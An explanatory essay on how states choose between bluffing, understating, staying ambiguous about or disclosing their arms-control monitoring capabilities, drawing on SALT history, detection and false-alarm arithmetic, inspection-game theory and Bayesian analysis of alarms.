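# Strategic ambiguity and bluffing about monitoring capability in arms control

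## What monitoring is, and what a state can say about it

An arms control agreement limits the weapons that rival states may build, test or deploy. Each state uses satellites, radio antennas, seismometers and sometimes inspectors to check whether the others are cheating, and must decide what to say about how well it can do this. It can overstate its ability, understate it, leave it ambiguous, or publish what its instruments can and cannot detect. People in arms control have long asked which of these policies helps an agreement hold.

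In June 1972, Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, considered whether the United States should officially admit that it had photographic satellites. It had just signed the first agreements of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) with the Soviet Union, and it relied on these satellites to check Soviet compliance. The press already wrote about them, but the government had never acknowledged them. Richelson (2007), in *Declassifying the “Fact of” Satellite Reconnaissance*, recounts that Melvin Laird, the secretary of defense, wanted to do so because he thought it would make it believable that Washington could catch violations without inspectors on Soviet soil. Kissinger rejected the idea. President Carter made the admission in 1978, and an intelligence official reported soon afterwards that it had not relieved public concern about SALT. The choice was hard even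 though nobody proposed lying and the only options were to make a true statement or stay silent.

### Watching and judging

Monitoring means collecting information about what another state does. *Verification* (1985), a book from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), gives examples ranging from photographing military bases from orbit to reading the other side's scientific journals. Verification means judging from that information whether the other side is keeping the treaty. The 1979 SALT II treaty, for instance, barred both sides from modifying a missile in ways that increased its throw-weight (roughly, the load it can carry) by more than 5 per cent. Recording the radio signals from a test flight is monitoring, while deciding that the missile now carries 7 per cent more, and that this breaks the treaty, is verification. SIPRI thought it quite possible that the techniques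 of the day could establish a 5 per cent change with only about 50 per cent confidence, which would leave much to judgement. Woolf (2011), in *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, a briefing for the US Congress, describes the decision about compliance as more political than technical.

The treaties call a state's own satellites, radars and listening posts its "national technical means". The term covers a satellite that counts missile silos but not an inspector who looks inside one. Woolf notes that the United States and Russia would run these systems with or without a treaty, because they supply ordinary military intelligence. No treaty defines the term. According to SIPRI's *Technology and politics*, American negotiators did not want to discuss their more sensitive systems with Moscow, and they feared that any system left off a list would lose legal protection. The Soviet side did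 not press for a definition either. The treaties have therefore been somewhat vague about monitoring, deliberately, from the start.

One measure of a monitoring system's quality is its detection probability, the chance that the watching state notices a violation, if one happens, and recognises it as one. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that civilian nuclear material stays out of weapons, uses such figures to plan its work. Its glossary gives the example of an inspection of fresh reactor fuel with a 50 per cent detection probability for gross defects, so the inspectors would have an even chance of finding out if dummy elements had replaced some of the fuel.

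The false alarm rate is the chance that a state in full compliance looks like a violator. The Clinton administration accused Russia of conducting an underground nuclear test at its Arctic test site, Novaya Zemlya. *False accusations, undetected tests and implications* (van der Vink, Park and colleagues, 1998) treats that accusation as a false alarm.

Public debate tends to mention only detection. In 1979 Harold Brown, then secretary of defense, said that American intelligence called a 90 to 100 per cent chance of detection "high confidence", 10 to 50 per cent "low", and anything under 10 per cent "very low". Listeners may not realize that "low confidence" can mean an even chance. In *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence*, the game theorist Barry O'Neill (1991) objects to any such scale because a government can detect every violation by alleging one on every scrap of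 evidence, but it will also accuse every innocent partner. A claim about detection is therefore incomplete, even when true, if it leaves out false alarms.

### What the other side believes

A secret monitoring system can detect a violation but cannot deter one. In Woolf's account, would-be violators are deterred when they believe that the likely drawbacks, including the consequences of discovery, outweigh the gains. Sensors affect that decision only through what the violator thinks they can do.

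O'Neill builds the same condition into an example with two detection systems. The weak one flags 30 per cent of violations and wrongly flags 20 per cent of compliant behaviour. The better one flags 76 per cent of violations and wrongly flags 10 per cent of compliant behaviour. A watched state that knows which system it faces cheats 53 per cent of the time against the weak one and 12 per cent of the time against the better one. The numbers are invented, but in general a better system deters more cheating only if the watched state knows about it. If the watching state installed the better system and told no one, the watched state would go on cheating at the old rate and get caught more often.

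A state may overestimate a rival's monitoring, fearing a satellite that cannot see through cloud, or underestimate it, dismissing an antenna that records every word. Actual capability also varies with location more than a single percentage suggests. Dewey (1987), in *The Verification Issue*, a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, discusses a large Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, which the United States charged was a breach of the 1972 treaty on missile defences. He notes that it went unnoticed for about 18 months because American intelligence did not know to look there. The same satellites would have spotted it at once at a known test range.

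### Four policies

A state overstates its monitoring capability when it claims a higher detection probability than it has. This is a bluff only if the state knows the claim is false, which outsiders can seldom prove. SIPRI complains that arms control enthusiasts assured the public that satellites could read car licence plates from 200 kilometres up. People who repeat that claim because they believe it may be overconfident, but they are not bluffing.

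A state may also understate its monitoring capability, for at least two reasons. It may want its rival to relax and expose itself. Or its officials may dislike a treaty and find it easier to call it unverifiable than to oppose it outright. SIPRI's *The politics of verification* suggests that the second motive may have been behind the Reagan administration's position that nobody could verify a ban on anti-satellite weapons. Other analysts had made a strong case that such a ban was verifiable, and many of the officials concerned seemed to oppose any ban. This evidence gives the suspicion some support, but it does not show that anyone knowingly gave a false estimate.

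Under strategic ambiguity, a state deliberately leaves others unsure what it can detect but makes no false statement. In *Revelation of "Fact Of" Satellite Reconnaissance*, written for Laird in 1972, Tucker, McLucas and three other senior Pentagon officials suggested a reply of this kind. It would tell questioners that the United States had a number of means of verification and did not discuss them even in broad terms. They reasoned that any statement would either show other countries which means mattered most or mislead the public.

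Silence is not always strategic in this sense. Much of the Pentagon's case for silence concerned diplomatic protests from third countries, embarrassment in Moscow, and the protection of intelligence in general. Its only argument about deterrence was that if the Soviets learned where American verification fell short, they might be tempted to cheat there.

Accurate disclosure means publishing what a state can and cannot detect, and how uncertain those judgments are. The idea came up in 1972. *Joint Paper on Disclosure* (Naka 1972), a draft from the office that ran the satellites, mentions that the State Department had listed two options beyond admitting that satellites existed. The United States could state how confident it was of verifying each part of the agreements, or it could disclose its capabilities in full. The other agencies all seemed to oppose both options as unwise or impractical.

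### Other kinds of ambiguity

The word "ambiguity" has several meanings in this literature. A state can be ambiguous about its weapons, as Israel is when it neither confirms nor denies having nuclear arms. It can also be ambiguous about its monitoring, leaving others unsure what it can see.

Treaty wording can also be ambiguous. O'Neill sorted twelve American accusations against the Soviet Union from the 1980s and found that six were mainly disputes about facts, such as whether underground tests had exceeded the permitted yield. Two were mainly about wording, such as what counted as "rapid" reloading of a missile interceptor. Better sensors would have helped settle the yield disputes but not the meaning of "rapid". O'Neill reserves "ambiguity" for the watcher's own uncertainty about whether the other side has complied, which is greatest when the odds are fifty-fifty. A government can be very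 uncertain in that sense while publicly claiming that it sees everything.

### Four audiences

SIPRI defines verification as demonstrating compliance, then asks "demonstrating to whom?" The Soviet Union might be demonstrating its compliance to the American president or to the Senate, which want different evidence. Claims about monitoring raise the same problem, because a state cannot choose who hears them.

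The monitored state studies what is said about monitoring to find weaknesses in it. The home legislature and public want reassurance, and in a democracy they may decide whether the treaty comes into force. Laird was thinking of this home audience in 1972, while his opponents worried largely about Moscow. Tucker and colleagues saw that a single disclosure could make Americans who were hearing of the satellites for the first time overconfident, while helping the Soviets better understand the satellites' shortcomings. Allies also pay attention because they rely on the treaty without owning the sensors, and some have sensors on their soil. Richelson records that when Carter was preparing to speak in 1978, officials drafted a cable to warn NATO allies and selected host governments beforehand.

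When governments decide what to say about their monitoring, they easily overlook their own analysts and officials. According to Tucker and colleagues, the secrecy rules of 1972 meant that even most Americans with ordinary security clearances had never been officially told that the reconnaissance satellites existed. People inside a government can know as little about its monitoring as outsiders do, yet they have to decide what an alarm means.

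### What counts as stability

An agreement's stability has three measures: how rarely states violate it, how rarely it leads to false accusations and crises, and whether states sign it and keep it in force. A policy can do well on one measure and badly on another. If a state understates its monitoring capability and its rival believes it, the rival may cheat and be caught, but a legislature that hears the same low estimate has good reason to reject the treaty.

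Less obviously, overstating a monitoring capability can make a state's own alarms less reliable. O'Neill's figures allow one to calculate this effect, although he did not run this case. Suppose a government with the weak system persuades its rival that it has the better one, and the rival then cheats 12 per cent of the time instead of 53. In 1,000 such decisions, the rival cheats 120 times, and the weak system raises 36 correct alarms. The rival complies the other 880 times, and the system raises 176 false alarms. The bluff greatly reduces violations, but about five in six alarms are now false. Without the bluff, about 63 per cent of the same system's alarms would have been correct.

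An analyst who knows both the system's true quality and the effect of the bluff will discount the alarms, but one who believes the government's boast will treat each alarm as about 50% likely to be real and may well recommend a public accusation on weak evidence. A government that bluffs successfully therefore needs unusually accurate internal records of what its system can do.

An accusation is also a claim about what the accusing state can detect, and it can put related treaties at risk. The Deep Cuts Commission's *Preserving the moratorium on explosive nuclear weapons tests* describes a speech on 6 February 2026 in which a senior State Department official accused China of nuclear testing. The speech marked the expiry of New START, the treaty that had limited American and Russian strategic weapons. Beijing had already denied running a secret test programme. The Loop's *US accusations of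 Chinese nuclear testing reshape arms control* argues that states making such charges should provide evidence and accept independent scrutiny, because routine allegations would make it easier to resume testing. However, publishing evidence also shows the accused state how it is being monitored.

### The scarecrow and the false sense of security

One view is that a state can deter violations by bluffing about its monitoring capability. Claiming a capability costs far less than building sensors, and a violator has to plan against whatever it cannot rule out. It must spend as much to hide from an imagined satellite as from a real one, and Woolf adds that concealment may also leave it less sure of the military value of the weapons it has hidden. A government that admits to a gap in its monitoring would therefore give up free deterrence.

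A bluff about monitoring capability can prompt the monitored state to take countermeasures, or steps to hide what it is doing. SIPRI reports that the Soviet Union began encrypting the radio signals from its missile tests in the mid-1970s, after learning through espionage how much American satellites could pick up. The American capability was real, but a convincing bluff could provoke the same response and keep working sensors from collecting useful information.

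The opposite intuition is that a false sense of security is worse than none. A contributor to The Foreign Service Journal (2009), the magazine of American diplomats, uses the term "feel-good verification" for inspection schemes with almost no chance of detecting anything. The contributor argues that observers conclude the problem is solved, so governments neglect other tools that might reduce the threat, and that the violator has more reason to cheat after seeing that nobody can catch it. The contributor recommends admitting when effective verification is out of reach, and adds that the United States can still sign an agreement that serves its interests.

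Dewey goes further and says that history has already refuted the scarecrow. The SALT negotiators assumed that the mere possibility of detection would deter, but the Soviets built the Krasnoyarsk radar anyway. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the historical record omits violations that fear of detection prevented. Dewey also argues that Moscow faced almost no penalty when Washington did catch it, which would have weakened deterrence whether the sensors were perfect or imaginary.

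The two sides differ mostly over who gets fooled. A bluff about monitoring works only if the rival cannot see through it. The critic's worst case is that the rival sees through it while the public at home does not. Dewey gives one reason to expect this when the bluffing state is a democracy. Moscow could learn a great deal about American arms control by following the press and congressional hearings, while Washington had no comparable sources on Moscow. If that is right, a closed state could keep up a bluff for longer than an open one.

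## How likely detection must be to deter a violation

A bluff about monitoring is useful only if the other side would behave differently when it thinks detection is more likely. The probability needed to deter a violation depends on what the violator stands to gain and lose, and it is often lower than public debate suggests.

Suppose a state is considering a secret violation. If nobody detects it, the state gains an amount g compared with complying. If the other side does detect it, the state loses an amount c, which covers everything that follows, such as sanctions or a rival's rearmament. Let p be the detection probability that the state itself believes in, which need not be the one its rival claims. On average a violation brings (1 − p)g − pc, and compliance brings zero. The state therefore does better to comply when

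p > g / (g + c).

If g is 2 and c is 8, the threshold is 2/10, or 0.2. A monitoring system that misses four violations out of five would be good enough, although it would rate as "low" confidence on Harold Brown's scale. The threshold would rise to 0.5 if successful cheating were worth 8, and to 0.8 if it were worth 32. Only the ratio of g to c matters, so doubling both leaves the threshold unchanged. Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, derives the same condition for agreements such as the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

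Deterring a violator can require a much lower chance of detection than reassuring the watching state does. *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation* (2026) considers spacecraft that would inspect satellites for nuclear warheads, which the treaty bans from orbit. If they checked a tenth of the satellites and recognised a warhead nine times out of ten, an inspector who found nothing could be only 43 per cent sure that there were no more than five warheads in orbit. But a state that had put up five would face a 37 per cent chance of discovery, which may be enough to deter it. By the formula above, it is enough if the gain is less than about 0.6 of the loss from exposure. The chance of discovery rises with the size of the violation, and the same inspections would give a 9 per cent chance of finding a single warhead and a 25 per cent chance of finding at least one of three.

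False alarms raise the threshold, because a state that may be accused anyway has less reason to comply. If a is the false alarm rate and h is what a wrongly accused state loses, Avenhaus's condition becomes p > (g + ah)/(g + c). The weak system in O'Neill's example has a 30 per cent chance of detection and a 20 per cent false alarm rate. With g still 2 and c still 8, the threshold would be 20 per cent if false alarms did no harm, and the system would deter. If a wrongly accused state loses 6, the threshold rises to 32 per cent and the system no longer deters.

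### What the formula leaves out

Sensors can raise p, but c depends on what governments do once they detect a violation. Half a century before Woolf, Iklé (1960) also argued that detection deters only through its consequences. His RAND Corporation study, *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, examined possible consequences ranging from the reaction of world opinion to military measures. He developed the argument in a 1961 article, "After Detection—What?". Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, quotes Iklé's warning that a violator may think it can "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction".

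Iklé distinguished restorative responses from punitive ones. A restorative response puts the military situation back to where it would have been without the treaty, for example by resuming tests after the other side has tested. Iklé doubted that this would deter much, and summed up the cheater's view as "heads you lose, tails we're even". In the formula, a purely restorative response makes c close to zero and the threshold close to 1, so only near-certain detection would deter. A punitive response leaves the violator worse off than if it had complied, but it also harms the injured state, which must spend more on defence and risk a faster arms race. To be deterred, the violator has to believe that its rival will accept that harm.

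Suppose the injured state responds to only some of the violations it detects, and the violator keeps its full gain whenever there is no response. Deterrence then depends on the chance of detection multiplied by the chance of a response. With g at 2 and c at 8, a government that responds to half of the violations it detects needs a detection probability of 0.4 instead of 0.2. If it responds to fewer than one in five, even perfect sensors will not deter a violation.

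Roberts's survey of the record up to 2001 suggests that responses to violations were often weak. He found few cases of violators returning to compliance except after a change of regime, as in Russia. Middle Eastern members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty showed little interest in restoring North Korea's compliance, and East Asian states showed little interest in restoring Iraq's. He also reports that many American allies had come to see Washington as unreliable in presenting evidence of violations, although some may have found it easier to dispute the evidence than to act on it. If he is right, a government that has overstated its evidence may find it harder to gather support for a penalty, which lowers c even when its sensors are excellent.

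Some work on newer kinds of agreement treats penalties as a separate question. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reviews eight proposals for international agreements on advanced AI. It covers detection and physical enforcement, including shutting down data centres, halting chip production and dismantling hidden facilities, but sets aside the institutions that would penalise a violator.

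Detection also has to come in time. *Timely inspection and deterrence* studies inspections with a "critical time", the longest a violation can go undetected before the agreement has failed in its purpose. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, applies the idea to a pause in AI development between two rival powers. Here p is the chance of detecting a secret restart while the other country can still respond. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the longer the pause has lasted, the faster a cheater can catch up. In Gan's example, the country that is behind would need 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause but less than 6 months two years later. As that time shrinks, the agreement needs more monitoring, and after about 19 months the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to one of the parties. These figures come from an illustrative model and are not meant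 as forecasts.

A system that only just meets its threshold works by persuading a state not to cheat, and gives little protection if the state cheats anyway. With g at 2 and c at 8, a detection probability just above 20 per cent is enough to deter, but a state that did cheat would go undetected almost 80 per cent of the time. Deterrence can therefore fail if the watching state misjudges g or c. If it thinks its rival would gain 2 from cheating and the true figure is 4, the real threshold is about 33 per cent, and a system with 25 per cent detection that looked adequate will not deter the rival.

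Finally, p varies with the method of cheating, which the violator chooses. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) argues that the detection probability of a set of checks is roughly that of its weakest part, since a rational violator will take the route where discovery is least likely. This assumes that the weak route isn't prohibitively expensive. If satellites would spot 90 per cent of new factories but inspectors would notice only 15 per cent of diversions from old ones, the figure to compare with the threshold is 15 per cent. A government that quoted only the 90 per cent, even honestly, would give a misleading impression of how much its monitoring deters.

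### When both sides choose at once

So far p has been fixed, but an inspector decides when to inspect, and inspections usually cost money and reduce goodwill. Game theorists call the resulting problem an inspection game. According to Avenhaus, the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency commissioned the first serious studies in the early 1960s.

In the simplest version, an inspector decides whether to inspect, and the inspected state decides at the same time whether to cheat. Suppose an inspection detects a violation half the time, and keep g at 2 and c at 8. Then no pair of definite choices is stable. If the inspector were certain to inspect, the state would comply. But if the state were certain to comply, the inspector would save the cost of inspecting, the state would then cheat, and the inspector would start inspecting again.

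The game still has a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither side would want to change on its own, but both sides must act at random. The inspector inspects 40 per cent of the time. An inspection catches half of violations, so a violation is detected with probability 0.2, the threshold at which the state is indifferent between cheating and complying. If an inspection costs 1 and catching a violation is worth 20 more to the inspector than missing it, the state must cheat 10 per cent of the time to leave the inspector indifferent between inspecting and not inspecting. The average benefit of an inspection is then 0.1 × 0.5 × 20 = 1, which equals its cost.

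Some cheating therefore continues, and the amount depends on the inspector's payoffs, not the cheater's. Suppose governments agree on harsher sanctions and c rises from 8 to 18. The threshold falls to 0.1 and the inspector can halve its inspections to 20 per cent, but the cheating rate stays at 10 per cent.

Avenhaus also models ticket inspections on public transport in Munich. In his model the transport authority should check a share of passengers equal to the fare divided by the fine. The share who travel without paying equals the cost of a check divided by the fine, regardless of the fare. He reports that the actual figures roughly fitted the rule for how often to check. But the city treasurer complained that fines covered only about half the cost of the inspectors, while the model predicts that fines will cover all of it. Avenhaus suspects that regular fare dodgers recognised the inspectors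 before the checks began. A model that assumes random inspections will overestimate p if the inspected party can anticipate them.

Wittman (1989) found in *Arms Control Verification and Other Games Involving Imperfect Detection* that states will use a better verification technology less often. The example above shows one reason. The inspector needs an overall detection probability of 0.2 whatever instruments it has, so it must inspect 40 per cent of the time if each inspection catches 50 per cent of violations, but only 25 per cent of the time if better instruments catch 80 per cent. The cheating rate in the example also falls, from 10 per cent to about 6. So a drop in the number of inspections is weak evidence that a government has lost interest in a treaty, since better equipment could equally explain it.

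In O'Neill's model, the inspected state knows how much it wants to cheat and makes a definite decision, while the observer knows only the range of possible motives. A cheating rate of 10 per cent then describes the observer's uncertainty. This is a more natural reading of the numbers, since no foreign ministry decides by lottery whether to break a treaty.

### Announcing the inspections

The result changes when the inspector moves first. Kilgour and Brams (1992) show in *Putting the Other Side "On Notice" Can Induce Compliance in Arms Control* that when the inspector and the inspected state choose simultaneously, none of the three possible equilibria involves certain compliance. If the inspector instead announces its inspection strategy in advance and credibly commits to it, it can deter violations with certainty, provided its detection probability is above a certain level. The outcome is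 then generally better for both sides.

von Stengel (2016), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, proves a general version and traces the idea to work by Michael Maschler in the 1960s. Game theorists call it inspector leadership. Surprisingly, the inspector doesn't need to inspect any more often than before. In the example above, it announces that it will inspect 40 per cent of the time, the same rate as in the simultaneous game. At that rate the state gains nothing by cheating and nothing by complying. But if it cheated, the inspector could announce 41 per cent and make cheating a losing choice, so the only stable outcome is that the state complies at 40. Suppose a missed violation costs the inspector 25 and a detected one costs it 5. Its average loss is 2.5 in the simultaneous game and 0.4 with the announcement, because it still pays for inspections but no longer suffers violations. The inspected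 state's average payoff is the same in both.

The announcement deters only if the state believes the inspector is committed to it. Once the state is complying, though, each inspection looks like a waste, and the inspector is tempted to skip it. O'Neill raises a related objection to models in which a government announces how much evidence it will need before it makes an accusation. Sometimes the evidence would cross that threshold even though the government privately thought the other side innocent and wanted to keep the treaty. A sensible government would not make the accusation then unless something forced it to, and O'Neill wants the modeller to say what that something is.

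An inspector could commit to an inspection rate in several ways. Von Stengel suggests using a "roulette wheel" whose odds others can verify. A treaty could also fix the rate, so that skipping inspections would break a rule. Avenhaus and Okada (1992), in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, say that various international safeguards systems already notify the inspected party of their procedures in advance. Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, the standard survey of the field, treat leadership, in which the inspector commits to a strategy first, as a natural part of the subject. International inspectorates can probably make such commitments more easily than national intelligence agencies, which can stop looking without anybody noticing.

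Avenhaus compares announcing the rate of inspections with announcing their dates, in a model of a single nuclear or chemical facility over one year. A thorough inspection at the end of the year is certain to uncover any violation, and one extra inspection during the year can uncover it earlier. A violator gains more the longer it goes undetected. If the inspected state can see whether the extra visit has taken place, it can start cheating straight afterwards. With error-free inspections, the penalty needed to deter cheating is then at least half of what the violator would gain from a full undetected year. If the state cannot see whether the visit has happened, a penalty worth about 37 per cent of that gain is enough. An inspectorate can therefore be open about how often and how well it inspects while keeping the timing secret. In these models the announcement is always true, so they support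 partial disclosure but not bluffing.

### Partners who need deterring and partners who do not

The threshold also assumes that the watching state knows what its partner would gain and lose from a violation. *Treaty Verification with an Uncertain Partner* (Weissenberger, 1991) drops that assumption. It considers a treaty that caps the size of underground nuclear tests, as one then in force did at 150 kilotons. One government measures the other's explosions with seismometers and challenges any test whose reading is above a chosen level. A lower level catches more violations but also leads to more challenges of innocent tests.

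The partner may be one of three types. A violator cheats however strict the verification is. A complier never cheats, even without monitoring. A deterrable partner would like to cheat but will comply if verification is strict enough. The government does not know which type it faces and can only assign a probability to each.

If the partner is very likely to be deterrable, the government should set the level just strictly enough to deter. Weissenberger points out that a level slightly too strict causes a few extra false challenges, while one slightly too lenient loses deterrence altogether, because the partner switches from complying to cheating. He thinks some margin of safety is natural. A government that overestimates its instruments may believe it has such a margin when its level is already too lenient to deter.

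If the partner is probably a complier, checking can do more harm than good. Suppose there are no violators, only compliers and deterrable partners, and that an accepted innocent test scores 1, an accepted violation 0 and a false challenge 0.5. If the deterring level produces false challenges 20 per cent of the time, checking lowers the average score by 0.1. Not checking lowers the score by 1 whenever the partner is deterrable, since it will then cheat. Checking at the deterring level is therefore better than not checking only if the chance that the partner is deterrable exceeds 10 per cent. A lenient level between the two, which catches flagrant violations without attempting to deter, may be best. Weissenberger finds that when the partner is probably a complier, not checking at all is strictly best only if challenging a violation does nothing to limit the damage, which leads back to Iklé's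 question.

He was writing as relations between Washington and Moscow improved, and some arms control specialists were starting to argue for less verification. He notes that his results support their view to the extent that the Soviet Union had become a likely complier. A claim about monitoring can change the behaviour of only the deterrable type, since a complier would comply without it and a violator ignores it.

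### Why a better system can leave more doubt

In 1981 Eugene Rostow, then director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, said the Reagan administration would seek verification provisions that made ambiguous situations less likely. O'Neill argues that this was the wrong goal because a better verification system can produce more ambiguous evidence.

The reason is Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a belief with new evidence. It combines the probability of a violation before the evidence arrives, called the prior, with how much more often the system raises an alarm for guilty states than for innocent ones. Suppose the prior is 30 per cent, and the system detects 90 per cent of violations with a 10 per cent false alarm rate. In 10,000 such cases, the 3,000 violations produce 2,700 correct alarms and the 7,000 innocent cases produce 700 false alarms, so 79 per cent of the 3,400 alarms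 are correct.

If the government then improves the system to 95 per cent detection and 5 per cent false alarms, and the other side knows this, the other side cheats less and the prior falls to 5 per cent. In 10,000 cases there are 500 violations, which produce 475 correct alarms, and 9,500 innocent cases, which produce 475 false ones. An alarm now means a 50 per cent chance of guilt, so the government is less sure what to conclude from an alarm than it was with the weaker system. O'Neill imagines its officials asking whether the other side would dare to cheat against such a good system.

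The better system still reduces undetected violations from 300 to 25 and false alarms from 700 to 475. In O'Neill's own example, where detection improves from 30 to 76 per cent, the chance of guilt after an alarm falls from 63 to 50 per cent, but the chance of guilt when there is no alarm falls from 50 to 3 per cent. With the weak system, the observer should always accuse after an alarm, but with the better one it should do so only about 62 per cent of the time. This makes the decision harder, but O'Neill argues that verification exists to deter violations and reduce false alarms, not to make officials' decisions easy.

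Reasonable people can also disagree about the same alarm because they start with different priors. Suppose a monitoring system detects 90 per cent of violations and gives a false alarm in 10 per cent of cases where there is no violation. After an alarm, an official who initially thought a violation 30 per cent likely would put the probability at 79 per cent, while a colleague who started at 5 per cent would put it at 32 per cent. Both have read the data correctly, and better data about that one event may not settle their disagreement quickly.

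A better monitoring system doesn't always reduce cheating. O'Neill constructs a second case in which the detection rate rises only from 44 to 46 per cent, while the false alarm rate falls from 20 to 10 per cent. The observer responds by becoming more cautious about accusations. The inspected state expects that caution, and its chance of cheating rises slightly, from 12.5 to 14.3 per cent. Both sides still prefer the new system because it leads to far fewer false accusations. The numbers are invented to show that this can happen, so they aren't evidence of how often it does.

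### False confidence

Bayes' rule gives the right answer only if the detection and false alarm rates are right. Analysts who believe an inflated detection rate will trust alarms too much, as in the earlier example of a bluff with O'Neill's weak system. The most dangerous mistakes come when there is no alarm, because these analysts will be too confident that no violation has occurred.

Suppose officials believe that their system detects 90 per cent of violations with a 10 per cent false-alarm rate, but it actually detects 50 per cent with a 20 per cent false-alarm rate. The prior probability of cheating is 30 per cent. The table shows the probability that the other side is cheating, first as the officials would calculate it and then as calculated from the true figures. The last row assumes that a violation continues through three checks, each with an independent chance of catching it.

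| Evidence | Officials' estimate | True chance of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| One alarm | 79% | 52% |
| One check without an alarm | 4.5% | 21% |
| Three checks without an alarm | 0.06% | 9.5% |

After one check that finds nothing, the officials put the chance of a violation below one in twenty, when it is actually more than one in five. Their relative error grows with each further check that finds nothing. After three, they are almost certain of compliance, and the risk is about 160 times what they think. If the violation is somewhere the system cannot detect it, even the third column is too optimistic, because repeated checks of the wrong place add no information.

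Mistakes about alarms are easier to discover than mistakes about silence, because other states dispute accusations. Officials who accuse another state after putting the chance of a violation at 79 per cent, when it should be 52, will face denials and demands for proof, and may learn from them that their system is worse than they thought.

The size of the officials' error depends heavily on what the rival believes. If the rival accepts the inflated figures and cheats only 5 per cent of the time, the chance of a violation after the poor system finds nothing is about 3 per cent. The officials will estimate 0.6 per cent, which is wrong but not disastrously so. The error is much worse if the rival has seen through the claim, perhaps because its own spies or scientists have measured the gap between claimed and real capability, and goes on cheating 30 per cent of the time. Officials who overestimate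 both their instruments and the claim's deterrent effect will still estimate 0.6 per cent when the true figure is 21 per cent.

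## When a claim about detection is believed

A government knows more about its own sensors than its rival does. Economists call this private information, and it makes boasts about monitoring hard to believe. Whether its sensors are excellent or poor, a government gains if its rival believes that it would catch half of all violations, and it gives nothing up by saying so. A rival that works this out will ignore the statement and keep its earlier estimate.

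Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, use the film *Dr. Strangelove* to show how a true claim can be disbelieved. The Soviet ambassador reveals a machine that will destroy all life on Earth if the United States attacks, and an American general dismisses it as a trick, although the machine is real. Green and Long expect that a state that merely announced it could find its rival's submarines would also be disbelieved.

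### Silence as a deterrent

Take again the state that gains 2 from an undetected violation and loses 8 from a detected one, and so complies if it expects a detection probability above 0.2. The government watching it has either strong sensors, which catch a violation with probability 0.5, or weak ones, which catch it with probability 0.05. The state does not know which, but puts the chance of strong sensors at q. If the government says nothing, the state expects a detection probability of

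0.5q + 0.05(1 − q) = 0.05 + 0.45q,

which exceeds 0.2 when q is greater than one third.

If q is 0.4, the expected chance of detection is 0.23 and the state complies, whichever government it faces. Without lying, the weak government has deterred a violation that it would almost certainly have missed. If q is 0.2, the expected chance is 0.14 and the state cheats against both. In 100 such cases there would be 100 violations, of which the 20 strong governments would catch 10 and the 80 weak ones would catch 4.

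If strong governments can prove how good their sensors are and always do so, the state knows that a silent government is weak, and cheats. Proof reduces violations from 100 to 80 when q is 0.2, but raises them from 0 to 60 when q is 0.4. Whether openness prevents violations therefore depends on what rivals believed beforehand, which governments rarely know precisely.

A strong government does not need to prove its capability when q is 0.4, because silence already deters its rival. But it may be unsure what the rival stands to gain. If a violation is worth 4 to the rival instead of 2, the threshold is one third, so an expected detection probability of 0.23 is too low to deter, and the strong government has a reason to prove its capability. If sensors come in many grades, disclosure can spread step by step. The governments with the best sensors reveal them, which makes those that stay silent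 look worse. The next best then reveal theirs to stand apart, and this continues until only the weakest stay silent. Economists call this unravelling.

A government may withhold proof of its monitoring capability because the proof also informs its rival. Suppose the proof would help the rival hide better, reducing the probability of detection from 0.5 to 0.3. That is still above the 0.2 needed for deterrence, so the proof is worth giving. If the probability would fall to 0.15, giving proof would destroy the deterrent. The government would then stay silent however good its sensors were, so its rival could not infer weakness from silence. Ambiguity therefore lasts longest where countermeasures are easy.

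### How many bluffs a claim can survive

Claims made without evidence can still have some value if lying carries some risk. Suppose 20 of 100 governments have strong monitoring, and all 20 say so. If 40 of the 80 weak governments say the same, one claim in three is true, and the average detection probability among the claimants is exactly 0.2, the threshold for deterrence. If slightly fewer weak governments bluff, the claim protects everyone who makes it, but if slightly more do, it protects no one, including the governments telling the truth. Weak governments that keep quiet get no protection either way.

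The risk of exposure might keep bluffs scarce. If a government with weak monitoring would gain 10 by preventing a violation and lose 50 if caught lying, bluffing is no longer worthwhile once the chance of exposure passes 20 per cent. The American openness that Dewey complained about therefore also had an advantage. It made a lie more likely to be exposed, so Moscow had more reason to believe an honest American claim than Washington had to believe a Soviet one.

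### Proof and its price

A government that wants its detection claims believed on evidence, not just trust, can demonstrate its sensors, build a record of accurate claims over time, or name a particular violation that others can check. Any of these may show the rival something about its monitoring capability.

The best-documented case of demonstration concerns submarines. In International Security's podcast *Concealing and Revealing Clandestine Military Capabilities* (2021), the political scientist Austin Long recounts how the United States tracked Soviet missile submarines in the 1960s in great secrecy. John Walker's spy ring in the US Navy told Moscow. The Soviet navy then built missiles of much longer range, so its submarines could stay near home, protected by its own forces, and the United States needed years to regain some of its ability to track them. In the 1980s American admirals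 discussed the regained ability quite openly in Congress. A former official told Long and his co-author that the aim was to show Moscow a mountain too high to climb. The admirals had come to think that the Soviet Union would struggle to build quiet submarines even if it knew exactly why it needed them.

Green and Long (2020) conclude from this history, in *Conceal or Reveal?*, that a state is more likely to reveal a secret capability if it has other ways of doing the same job and if the rival would be slow to respond. The tracking of the 1960s met neither condition, since Washington had few other sources of warning of a major war and expected the Soviets to fix the problem fairly easily. By the 1980s the second condition held. Long judges the later openness "fairly effective", although the evidence he describes is more about what American officials intended than what Soviet officials concluded.

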